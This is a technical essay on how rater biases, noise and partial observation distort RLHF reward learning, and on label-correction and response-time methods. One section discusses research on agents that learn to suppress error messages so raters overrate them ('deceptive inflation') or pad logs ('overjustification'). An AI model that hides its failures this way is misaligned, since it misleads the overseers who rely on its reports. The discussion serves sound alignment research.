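Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, come closest to measuring the bias towards longer answers. They had a language model answer 30 legal tasks and told it to make each answer excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects. Across 1,530 comparisons, practising lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time. But the answer intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons.

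To separate quality from length, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in some pairs with a new one, written to the same instructions but longer than the excellent answer. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 comparisons matched to ones they had judged before. They chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of the new comparisons, down from 70.3% in the earlier ones.

In Xing's terms, the log odds for the excellent answer fell from 0.86 to −0.25. If lengthening the weaker answer only reversed the pull, then βΔ is 0.30 and the pull is 0.56, so length had almost twice as much influence as everything else. Yang and colleagues do a similar calculation in percentage points and attribute about 66% of the lawyers' original advantage over chance to length.

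They caution that this isn't a pure measure of bias, because a longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis and rewriting it may have changed its quality in other ways. The fall itself is clear, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41 points, but it's unclear whether most lawyers now preferred the weaker answer. Even if all 300 judgments were independent, 43.7% would be only about two standard errors below half, and they may not be independent because they came from just 12 people.

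The lawyers seem to have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. They chose the better, and almost always longer, answer 64% of the time in the quarter of the original comparisons with the smallest difference in length, and 66% in the quarter with the largest. The cycle test would miss a pull proportional to the difference in length, because such a pull cancels around a loop of three outputs. A pull of 0.56 towards the longer answer, whatever the difference, would leave 0.56 + 0.56 − 0.56 = 0.56 around the loop.

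Experts also miss errors that nobody has pointed out to them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that assesses teaching videos. When researchers planted errors in some of its assessments, experts disagreed with 44% of the flawed assessments and 10% of the correct ones. The experts rated single assessments, but a rough calculation can apply the same detection rate to comparisons. Suppose 44% of raters notice an error and choose the other output. If the remaining 56% choose at random, 72% of all raters choose the better output. If at least 90% of the 56% prefer the flawed output because it reads better, the flawed output wins a majority.

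Majority voting magnifies whichever answer is more common, so adding votes can increase the error rate when that answer is wrong. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this effect with medical images in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. In one condition they knew that only 10% of the pictures showed cancerous cells, and on average they missed 51.1% of those. Taking the majority of seven judgments raised the miss rate in that condition, but lowered both misses and false alarms in more balanced conditions.

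The students' bias resembles the α in Xing's derivation. Someone who knows that 90% of cells are harmless will make fewer mistakes overall by leaning towards "harmless" in doubtful cases, though more of the remaining mistakes will be missed cancers. Raters who check outputs for a rare safety problem may behave the same way, but the experiment didn't test this.

Language models used as raters share mistakes too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority verdict of nine models was right 72.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time, given how accurate the models were on different items. The fact that some items are harder for every model explained only 6.8% of this shortfall. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

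*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when judges' errors concentrate in one subset of items, the majority of judges can be wrong on those items even as the correlation between their errors across the whole set falls. A developer who checks only the overall correlation could therefore miss a bias confined to the hardest comparisons.

High disagreement is harder to interpret. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026), experts who rated AI responses disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. For one factor, boundaries, the intraclass correlation was 0.087, so differences between the responses accounted for only about 9% of the variation in ratings. A reward model trained on such judgments would tend to learn small reward gaps, even if the choice of response matters a great deal. But the experts may have been applying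 different clinical standards, in which case their disagreement is not error, because the responses have no single correct order.

The problem also doesn't seem to come from a few bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently people judged similar items in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of unreliable annotators. This measure can miss a shared bias, though, because people who have the same bias can still be very consistent.

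### Raters who see only part of what happened

Some differences are hidden because raters see only part of what happened. A software agent may run hundreds of commands but show the user only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only a partial record like this, forms beliefs about what happened, and chooses according to the average reward under those beliefs.

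In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers here are made up for illustration. An installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, a failure with the error message in the log is worth −4, a failure with the message suppressed is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. An agent that leaves the messages on earns 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 on average, while one that suppresses them earns 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 6 = −0.5.

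When the log contains no record of the installation, raters can't tell a hidden failure from an installation that the agent never tried. If they put the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, they value that log at −0.6. The agent that suppresses messages then appears to earn 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.2, and training on the raters' choices favours it. Raters would prefer the reported failure only if they put the chance of a hidden one above two thirds.

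Each output here has a single believed value, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly. The cycle test detects no problem, and new labels from raters with the same view and beliefs agree with the scores.

Lang and colleagues prove that training on believed values leads to at least one of two failures. Let J be a policy's true average reward and J_obs the average that raters believe it earns. Also let E⁺ be the average amount by which raters overestimate the reward, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

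$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

A policy that maximises J_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that maximises J, assuming neither policy maximises both. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher, so E⁺ has risen (which the paper calls deceptive inflation) or E⁻ has fallen (which it calls overjustification). The agent that hides errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and an agent that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove it did the work is an example of overjustification. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see.

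Knowing the raters' beliefs exactly would help, but it would not always be enough to recover the reward function. Even with that knowledge, choices determine the reward of each sequence of events only up to a constant and any changes that average to zero under all of the raters' beliefs. For example, a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so their choices determine only the average value of the two cases, weighted by how likely raters think each one is. A reward function that greatly overvalues success with messages suppressed can still fit all the choices if it undervalues success without suppression enough to keep that average the same.

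In a small simulated test, Lang and colleagues gave the learner the correct belief model, and it found the best policy in three of four settings, while the standard method found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory says the choices left the reward ambiguous in that setting. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. But they acknowledge that beliefs differ between people and are hard to specify in complex environments.

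Beliefs about an agent's abilities can also mislead raters who see everything it did. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car turns out to be less capable, it may learn from that choice to take the cliff road and then fall off. The researchers also primed human raters to change their beliefs about an agent's abilities, and the raters' preferences shifted significantly. A developer's instructions could therefore give all the raters the same wrong belief.

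### How far a wrong rater model can mislead

No model of raters will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for demonstrations, where a learner infers rewards from a person's actions instead of their comparisons. It measures the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behavior and the behavior the model predicts.

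Their first result is that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, a person's behaviour can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the assumed model and still produce a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. When actions are continuous, a narrow spike of probability at a few points barely affects the divergence but greatly changes how likely the observed data are.

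Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, and the construction can't carry over directly to comparisons, because a choice between two outputs leaves no room for narrow spikes. Their second result adds an assumption that rules them out. The log probability of each action has to curve downwards as the reward parameters change, with curvature of at least c. It follows that

$$\text{average squared error in the reward parameters}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{average divergence}.$$

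A more accurate human model then guarantees a smaller maximum error in the reward. Small errors in the human model did not lead to large reward errors in simulated tasks with biases such as short-sightedness, or in a lunar-landing game with real players.

The same reasoning shows why hidden differences are a problem for comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature for one comparison is p(1 − p), and c is its smallest value over the range of possible gaps. If gaps lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2 and the factor 2/c is about 10. If they lie between −5 and 5, the factor is about 300, so the bound allows large errors even when the model of raters is nearly right.

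The average divergence can also be small when the Bradley–Terry model is badly wrong about a few important pairs. Suppose it is exactly right on 99% of comparisons. On the other 1%, the first output's true reward is 5 lower than the second's, but 73% of raters choose it because its flaw is hidden and its style is polished. These pairs add only 0.03 to the average divergence, yet the reward model scores the worse output higher in every pair.

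A developer has to make the rater model more accurate to benefit from the linear bound, but can't tell from raters' choices whether a change has done so. A model with a pull of 1.5 and a model with no pull can fit the same labels equally well but rank the outputs differently.

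## Correcting labels and collecting more than a choice

Choices alone can't show which model of the raters is right. A method that corrects preference labels without new data therefore has to rely on an assumption about where the errors are. Other methods collect additional data, such as how long each rater took to decide.

### Smoothing every label

The simplest assumption is that a fixed share ε of the labels are flipped, regardless of the comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier corrections for DPO based on this assumption. In ordinary DPO, each label pushes the model towards the rater's choice with weight 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model currently gives to that choice.

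The first correction, cDPO (2023), smooths the labels by treating each one as if a share ε of raters had chosen the other output. The force becomes 1 − p − ε, which is zero when p reaches 1 − ε. With ε = 0.3, the model never exceeds 70% confidence, however large the reward gap is.

The second, rDPO (2024), increases the force of every label to 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε). Wrong labels gain as much as correct ones, but there are fewer of them. With ε = 0.3, every label gains 0.75, so the correct 70% add 0.525 on average and the wrong 30% subtract 0.225. The net gain of 0.3 exactly offsets the average force lost to flipped labels.

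Neither correction identifies which labels are wrong. If the extra errors occur mostly on hard comparisons, a single ε corrects too much on easy ones and too little on hard ones.

### A flip probability for each comparison

Xu and colleagues let ε vary between comparisons. They assume that a rater first chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that something else, such as distraction or tampering, then flips the label with probability ε. The probability of the observed label is

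$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

Their method, FA-DPO, predicts ε from the two outputs' lengths, their log probabilities under the language model, and the rewards implied by the policy. It uses the average and the absolute difference of each, which gives six features. Long or improbable text is harder to read, so raters may make more mistakes on it. Training first warms up the flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the policy.

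The force of each label is now

$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose ε = 0.3 and the model gives the rater's choice a probability of only 10%. In ordinary DPO this label would have a force of 0.9, but here it has a force of 0.11. If ε is above one half, the force is negative and the model learns to prefer the output labeled as rejected.

Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the same model as clean labels would, provided the flip probabilities ε are right. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly, provided the preference probabilities p are right. Neither proof covers learning both at once, which is harder because many combinations of p and ε produce the same share of labels for each response. Only the assumption that ε depends on a few features in a simple way can separate p from ε.

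Even under that assumption, reversing all the scores and replacing every ε with 1 − ε leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The loss is therefore the same for the true order and its exact opposite, so the starting point of training determines which one the model learns. This may be one reason the warm-up phase is so important. On the HH_Golden dataset with 20% of labels flipped, test accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it.

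To test the method, Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to a randomly chosen function of the same kinds of features. They gave the learner only the length features, so that its flip model would be somewhat wrong. The table shows accuracy on unflipped test pairs with 40% of the training labels flipped.

| Model and dataset | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
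| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The gains are large, but the errors followed a pattern that the method was built to find. On UltraFeedback, the small Pythia model was more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10% (67.2%). The results without added flips are more informative about real raters. In that setting, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its answers beat the starting model's no more often than DPO's did (66.9% against 67.0%). Another language model judged the answers.

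### Dropping labels that disagree with their neighbours

Pan and colleagues assume that a correct label usually agrees with the labels of similar texts. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains on single outputs labelled good or bad. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost, and repeats the last three of these steps throughout training:

1. A frozen language model turns every prompt and output into a vector, z.
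2. The reward model predicts a score for every example.
3. The method computes the cost of matching each label r_i to each predicted score r̂_j, which is ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j). The first term is large when the texts differ, and the second when the label and the score differ.
4. It finds the cheapest way to match a share κ of the labels, and updates the reward model on those labels only.

Suppose a rater labels an answer bad, but the reward model scores it and all similar answers as good. The method heavily penalizes matching this label to the prediction for a similar answer, because the scores disagree, or to a low-scoring prediction, because the text is different. It therefore leaves the label out.

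Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail if an adversary makes the noise look like a systematic pattern. Ordinary bias can have the same effect. If raters favour long answers, a long answer's neighbours are mostly other long answers with the same inflated labels, so the few accurate labels look like outliers.

Pan and colleagues flipped training labels in three datasets, trained a small network on frozen embeddings, and measured its squared error on unflipped test labels. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM reduced the error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 other correction methods had errors of 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062.

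A version without the text vectors did almost as well, at 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062. Most of the gain therefore came from dropping labels to which the reward model itself gave low probability, and similarity between texts added little. Reinforcement learning on the corrected rewards also raised Qwen2.5-7B's safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests.

The best κ was roughly the share of correct labels. Pan and colleagues knew this share because they had flipped the labels themselves, but a developer with real data would have to estimate it.

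### Wrong labels on close pairs

None of these methods can reliably tell a wrong label from a correct one when the two outputs are close in reward. Suppose a flip model gives a comparison a 20% chance of having its label flipped (ε = 0.2). If only 5% of raters would really choose the output labelled as preferred, the probability that the label was flipped is 83%. If 50% would choose it, the probability is 20%, the same as before seeing the label. On a near-tie, the label is almost no evidence of a flip, and the flip model has to rely on what it learned from other pairs. Xu and colleagues also removed the UltraFeedback pairs with close scores before adding flips, so their main experiment hardly tests this case.

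A wrong label on a close pair often needs no correction. At a reward gap of 0.2, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model choose the worse output 45% of the time, and the reward model learns that the gap is small from how often they do so. If a developer flipped every label that a preliminary model disagreed with, the labels would become unanimous and the gap would look large.

SelectiveRM can cause the same problem by dropping labels. Suppose half the data are clearly good answers that 95% of raters label good, and the other half are borderline answers that 60% label good. Then 22.5% of all labels are "bad". If κ is 77.5%, the optimal matching drops them all, and the borderline answers look as good as the clear ones. This kind of correction can protect the order when most raters are right, but it destroys information about the size of the gaps. When most raters are wrong, it removes the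 correct labels.

### Why faster choices suggest wider gaps

People tend to decide faster when the difference between two options is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose the larger of two numbers, their favourite colour, or one of two gambles.

Diffusion models explain this by treating a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a rate equal to the reward gap Δ, with random fluctuations on the way. The person decides when it reaches a threshold, a for the first option or −a for the second. A wide gap gets the evidence there quickly, while a narrow gap leaves it wandering. In the simplest version, known as the EZ diffusion model, the preference probability and the mean decision time are

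$$p=\sigma(2a\Delta),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{a}{\Delta}\tanh(a\Delta).$$

The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with reliability β = 2a, so more cautious people are slower and more reliable. The table uses a = 1. Its last column shows how many choices without response times are needed to estimate the reward gap as precisely as one choice with a response time. This column applies a variance formula from *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) to a single pair.

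| Reward gap | Better output chosen | Mean decision time | Choices worth one choice with a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | about 190 |

As the reward gap grows from 2 to 4, the share of correct choices rises by less than two percentage points, but the decision time halves. Decision times are therefore most useful where choices are nearly unanimous and the Bradley–Terry estimate is least stable.

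Under this model, response times can also separate reliability from the size of the gap. Cautious raters with a = 2 facing a gap of 0.25 and hasty raters with a = 0.5 facing a gap of 1 both choose the better output 73% of the time, but the cautious raters take 16 times as long on average. This separation works only if the fluctuations in the evidence are equally strong in both cases, because the model measures reward in units of those fluctuations.

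### A test of the true order

If the noise can have any shape, choices alone don't reveal which output is better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times sometimes do. Suppose a share p of raters choose output x and the rest choose y. Let F_x(t) be the share of those choosing x who have decided by time t, and define F_y(t) in the same way. Then x is at least as good as y if

$$(1-p)\,F_y(t)\;\le\;p\,F_x(t)\qquad\text{for every } t.$$

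In other words, whenever we stop the clock, at least as many raters have chosen x as have chosen y.

The proof assumes that a rater decides faster the larger the difference D they perceive between the outputs, in either direction. The exact relationship doesn't matter. Raters who have decided by time t are then those who perceive a difference larger than some cut-off v. Since the condition holds at every t, the probability that D is above v is at least the probability that it is below −v, for every v. The average of D is

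$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\int_0^\infty\big[\Pr(D>v)-\Pr(D<-v)\big]\,dv,$$

which can't be negative if the bracket never is. As the noise averages zero, the average of D is the reward gap, so x is at least as good as y.

In an earlier example, 60% of raters perceived x as better by 1 and 40% perceived it as worse by 2, so y was better on average although x won the vote. The raters who choose y perceive the larger difference, so they decide first. Early on, more raters have chosen y, so the condition fails and the test is inconclusive. If the 40% perceived x as worse by only 1, both groups would be equally fast and the test would correctly show that x is better.

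The test can either confirm the majority's choice or be inconclusive. It can't reverse that choice, because its condition requires p to be at least one half once all the raters have decided. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that the test always finds the true order when the noise is symmetric or the raters follow a diffusion model, so a developer who accepts either assumption loses nothing by using it, given enough data.

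With symmetric noise, we can also use response times to rank outputs that nobody compared directly. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to C and 60% prefer B to C. For each pair, we take the response times of the raters who chose the winner and find the (1 − p)/p quantile, where p is the share of raters who chose it. This is the 25th percentile for A and about the 67th for B. If the time for A is shorter, A is better than B.

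This percentile works because perceived differences are distributed symmetrically around the gap Δ. Raters are therefore as likely to perceive a difference above 2Δ as one below zero, which has probability 1 − p. Among those who chose the winner, the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p are the raters who perceived a difference above 2Δ. The slowest of them took as long as a perceived difference of 2Δ requires, and that time is shorter when the gap is wider.

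This comparison is valid only if raters take equally long to judge the same perceived difference on both pairs, which is unlikely when the texts differ in length. Both methods also need the distribution of response times from many raters on the same pair, and neither can detect a bias that raters share, such as when most of them quickly prefer a polished but wrong answer.

### Estimating gaps from times

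*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses the diffusion model to estimate reward differences. If we code a choice of the first output as 1 and of the second as −1, the two formulas above give

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}}=\frac{\Delta}{a}.$$

At a gap of 0.5 with a = 1, for example, the mean choice is 0.46 and the mean time is 0.92, so their ratio is 0.5. The method computes this ratio for each pair and fits a linear reward function to the ratios by least squares. It assumes we can subtract the time people spend taking in the question before they start to weigh it, though ignoring that time made little difference in the paper's simulations.

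The paper applies the method to a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses which pairs to ask about and must find the best option within a limited total time. It fitted a diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then simulated further choices from the fitted models. Adding response times consistently reduced the chance of picking the wrong option. In a separate synthetic test with 50 questions per run, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. Since all the simulated raters followed the diffusion model that the estimator assumes, these results don't show how well it would work for real people whose response times have other causes.

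Most reward-modelling datasets have one label per pair, so there is no mean response time to divide by. Sawarni and colleagues train one model, t(x), to predict the mean response time for a comparison x, and another, r(x), to predict the reward gap. With the obvious loss, (Y − r(x)t(x))², where Y is the choice coded as 1 or −1, a predicted time that is 10% too high makes the estimated gap 9% too low.

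Their solution is a loss that also uses the observed time T and a rough first estimate of the gap, r₀, which can come from ordinary Bradley–Terry training:

$$\Big(Y-\big(T-t(x)\big)\,r_0(x)-r(x)\,t(x)\Big)^2.$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the remaining error in the gap is

$$r-\Delta=\frac{(\bar T-t)\,(\Delta-r_0)}{t},$$

where T̄ is the true mean time. The two errors multiply, so each matters less when the other is small. If the predicted time is 10% too high and the first estimate of the gap is 20% too low, the final estimate is only about 2% too low. Statisticians call a loss with this property orthogonal.

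For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their own estimate grows much more slowly. They report that the orthogonal loss also did better in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one on preferences between images. They assume that all raters share one reward function, and note that in language tasks the time people need to take in a question may depend on the text.

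*ResponseRank* assumes less about how response times relate to gaps. It groups comparisons, for instance by annotator, and sorts each group from the fastest choice to the slowest. It then trains the reward model to give larger predicted gaps to faster choices within each group, where a gap is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's. It also adds a dummy item with a gap fixed at zero to the end of every list, which pushes the predicted gaps to be positive and so to agree with the choices. The probability of a list is the product of the probabilities of picking each item in turn, where the probability of picking an item with gap s is proportional to e^s among the items that remain.

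Suppose the model predicts a gap of 2 for one comparison and 1 for another. If the rater made the first choice faster, the list has probability

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e+1}\times\frac{e}{e+1}=0.49.$$

If the rater made the second choice faster, the probability is 0.22, so training would bring the two gaps closer together or reverse their order. When a group contains only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

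In synthetic tests, *ResponseRank* matched the Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% as much data. It also recovered the relative sizes of the gaps better, as measured by the correlation between true and predicted gaps. These tests included raters who worked at different speeds, a difference the grouping is meant to handle.

### Response times from real people

*ResponseRank* performed poorly when it used real annotation times from MultiPref. The paper suggests that these times were misleading because the annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge several separate qualities and write justifications. A simpler task might give more useful times. Agreement between annotators did help, and using it let the method match the ordinary model's final benchmark score with about 30% fewer pairs.

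In Xing's analysis of the tilted-bar experiment, mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the widest gap. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while one choice carried 0.0001 bits.

A response time was about 350 times as informative about the size of the reward gap as a choice was, but it was still a weak signal. Identifying one of the four possible gap sizes with certainty can take up to 2 bits. A developer would have to combine many response times to learn much about any gap.

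Xing suggests that response times could separate a near-tie from a large difference that raters fail to resolve. I doubt they can when the difference is hidden. Everyone in the experiment could see both bars, so a wider gap made the decision easier. A rater who doesn't notice a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose sees two answers that look equally good, and probably takes as long to choose as if they were. In a diffusion model, the evidence drifts at a rate set by the difference the rater notices, so a large hidden gap and a small visible one produce the same choices and response times.

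Raters may also be slow to judge text because the outputs are long or confusing, or because they stopped to answer a message. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* mentions varying attention among crowdworkers as a limitation and suggests using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. A careless rater who skims both answers may also decide as quickly as one with a strong preference. If many people judge the same pair, careless choices split evenly, which shows that the quick decisions don't reflect a strong preference, but this check isn't possible with only one label per pair.

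### Repeated labels, ratings, anchors and expert review

Developers can collect other kinds of data, and the table shows what each could recover under favourable conditions. An anchor pair is a comparison whose true reward gap the developer already knows.

| Extra data | True order | Relative gaps | Scale of reward | Correction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels | Yes, if most raters are right | Only with a known link or chains of comparisons | No | No |
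| Response times | Yes, under weaker assumptions about noise | Yes, if a diffusion model holds | Only in units of the noise in the evidence | No |
| Strength ratings | Little beyond what choices show | Yes, if raters use the ratings consistently | Only if the ratings have a common unit | No |
| Anchor pairs | Yes, if raters treat other pairs in the same way | No, unless reliability is constant or anchors cover its variation | Yes | Yes, for the features that the anchors vary |
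| Expert or assisted review | Yes, if reviewers notice the difference | No | No | Partly |

Repeated labels reduce only random error. When most raters share a bias towards the worse output, repetition does not correct that bias, or the order, gaps or scale of the rewards.

**Strength ratings** are most useful for wide gaps. Suppose raters could report exactly how much better one output seemed to them, with the logistic noise of the Bradley–Terry model and β = 1. The average of n reports would estimate the gap with a variance of 3.3/n, whatever its size. Estimates from n choices have a variance of about 4/n near a gap of zero, but 57/n at a gap of 4. Real ratings are much cruder. When *ResponseRank* used MultiPref's two levels of strength, "slight" and "clear", its benchmark score was 0.6 percentage points higher than the ordinary model's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

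One rater may also call a difference "clear" that another would call "slight", so ratings don't provide a scale unless everyone uses a common unit, such as money. Ratings don't remove bias either, because a rater impressed by an answer's style will probably rate that answer as clearly better.

**Anchor pairs.** Because the developer knows the gap, anchor pairs can separate bias from reliability. Suppose we build two anchors, one in which the longer answer is better by 1 and one in which it is worse by 1. Raters choose the longer answer 92% of the time in the first and 62% in the second, so the log odds are 2.5 and 0.5. With a pull η towards length and reliability β,

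$$\eta+\beta=2.5,\qquad \eta-\beta=0.5,$$

which gives η = 1.5 and β = 1. If 73% of raters then choose the longer answer on an ordinary pair, the log odds are 1 and the reward gap is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The shorter answer is better, even though most raters rejected it. With 200 labels on each anchor, the standard errors of η and β would be about 0.15.

The developer has to define the gap in order to know it, for instance as the harm done by one planted factual error, and this definition sets the unit of reward. If we know only that the two gaps are equal in size, we can calculate the pull but not the reliability. The correction also assumes that raters treat ordinary pairs as they treat the anchors. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a language model's errors, and anchors that vary length can't be used to measure a bias towards confident prose.

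**Expert or assisted review.** Xing's analysis suggests that oversight methods help to the extent that they make raters more responsive to the differences that matter. If raters rarely notice a reward gap of 5 (β = 0.02), then by Xing's bound, finding the better output with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 labels. If a specialist or a fact-checking tool raised β to 1, a single label would be right 99.3% of the time.

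Review can also correct the order of two outputs without removing the bias toward polish. In an earlier example, a polished output was worse by 5, but raters with β = 0.1 and a pull of 0.6 chose it 52% of the time. Raising β to 0.5 with the same pull reduces this to 13%. Raters choose the better output more often only when β times the gap exceeds the pull, so they still favor a polished output that is slightly worse.

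This works only if experts notice the difference, and they often don't. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* seemed to favour longer answers, and many experts in *EduPanel* missed planted errors. Mixing expert labels with ordinary ones can also distort relative gaps, because the same gap looks wider when the raters are more reliable.

A developer can avoid this by using expert verdicts to check the ordinary labels instead of adding them to the training data. Suppose experts find that raters chose wrongly on 40% of pairs when the shorter answer was better, but on only 10% when the longer one was. If the gaps in the two groups are about equal, the log odds of choosing the longer answer are −0.4 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, which implies a bias of about 0.9 towards length. Unlike artificial anchors, these pairs contain the errors the language model makes, but the experts' verdicts show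 only which answer is better and can't supply the scale.
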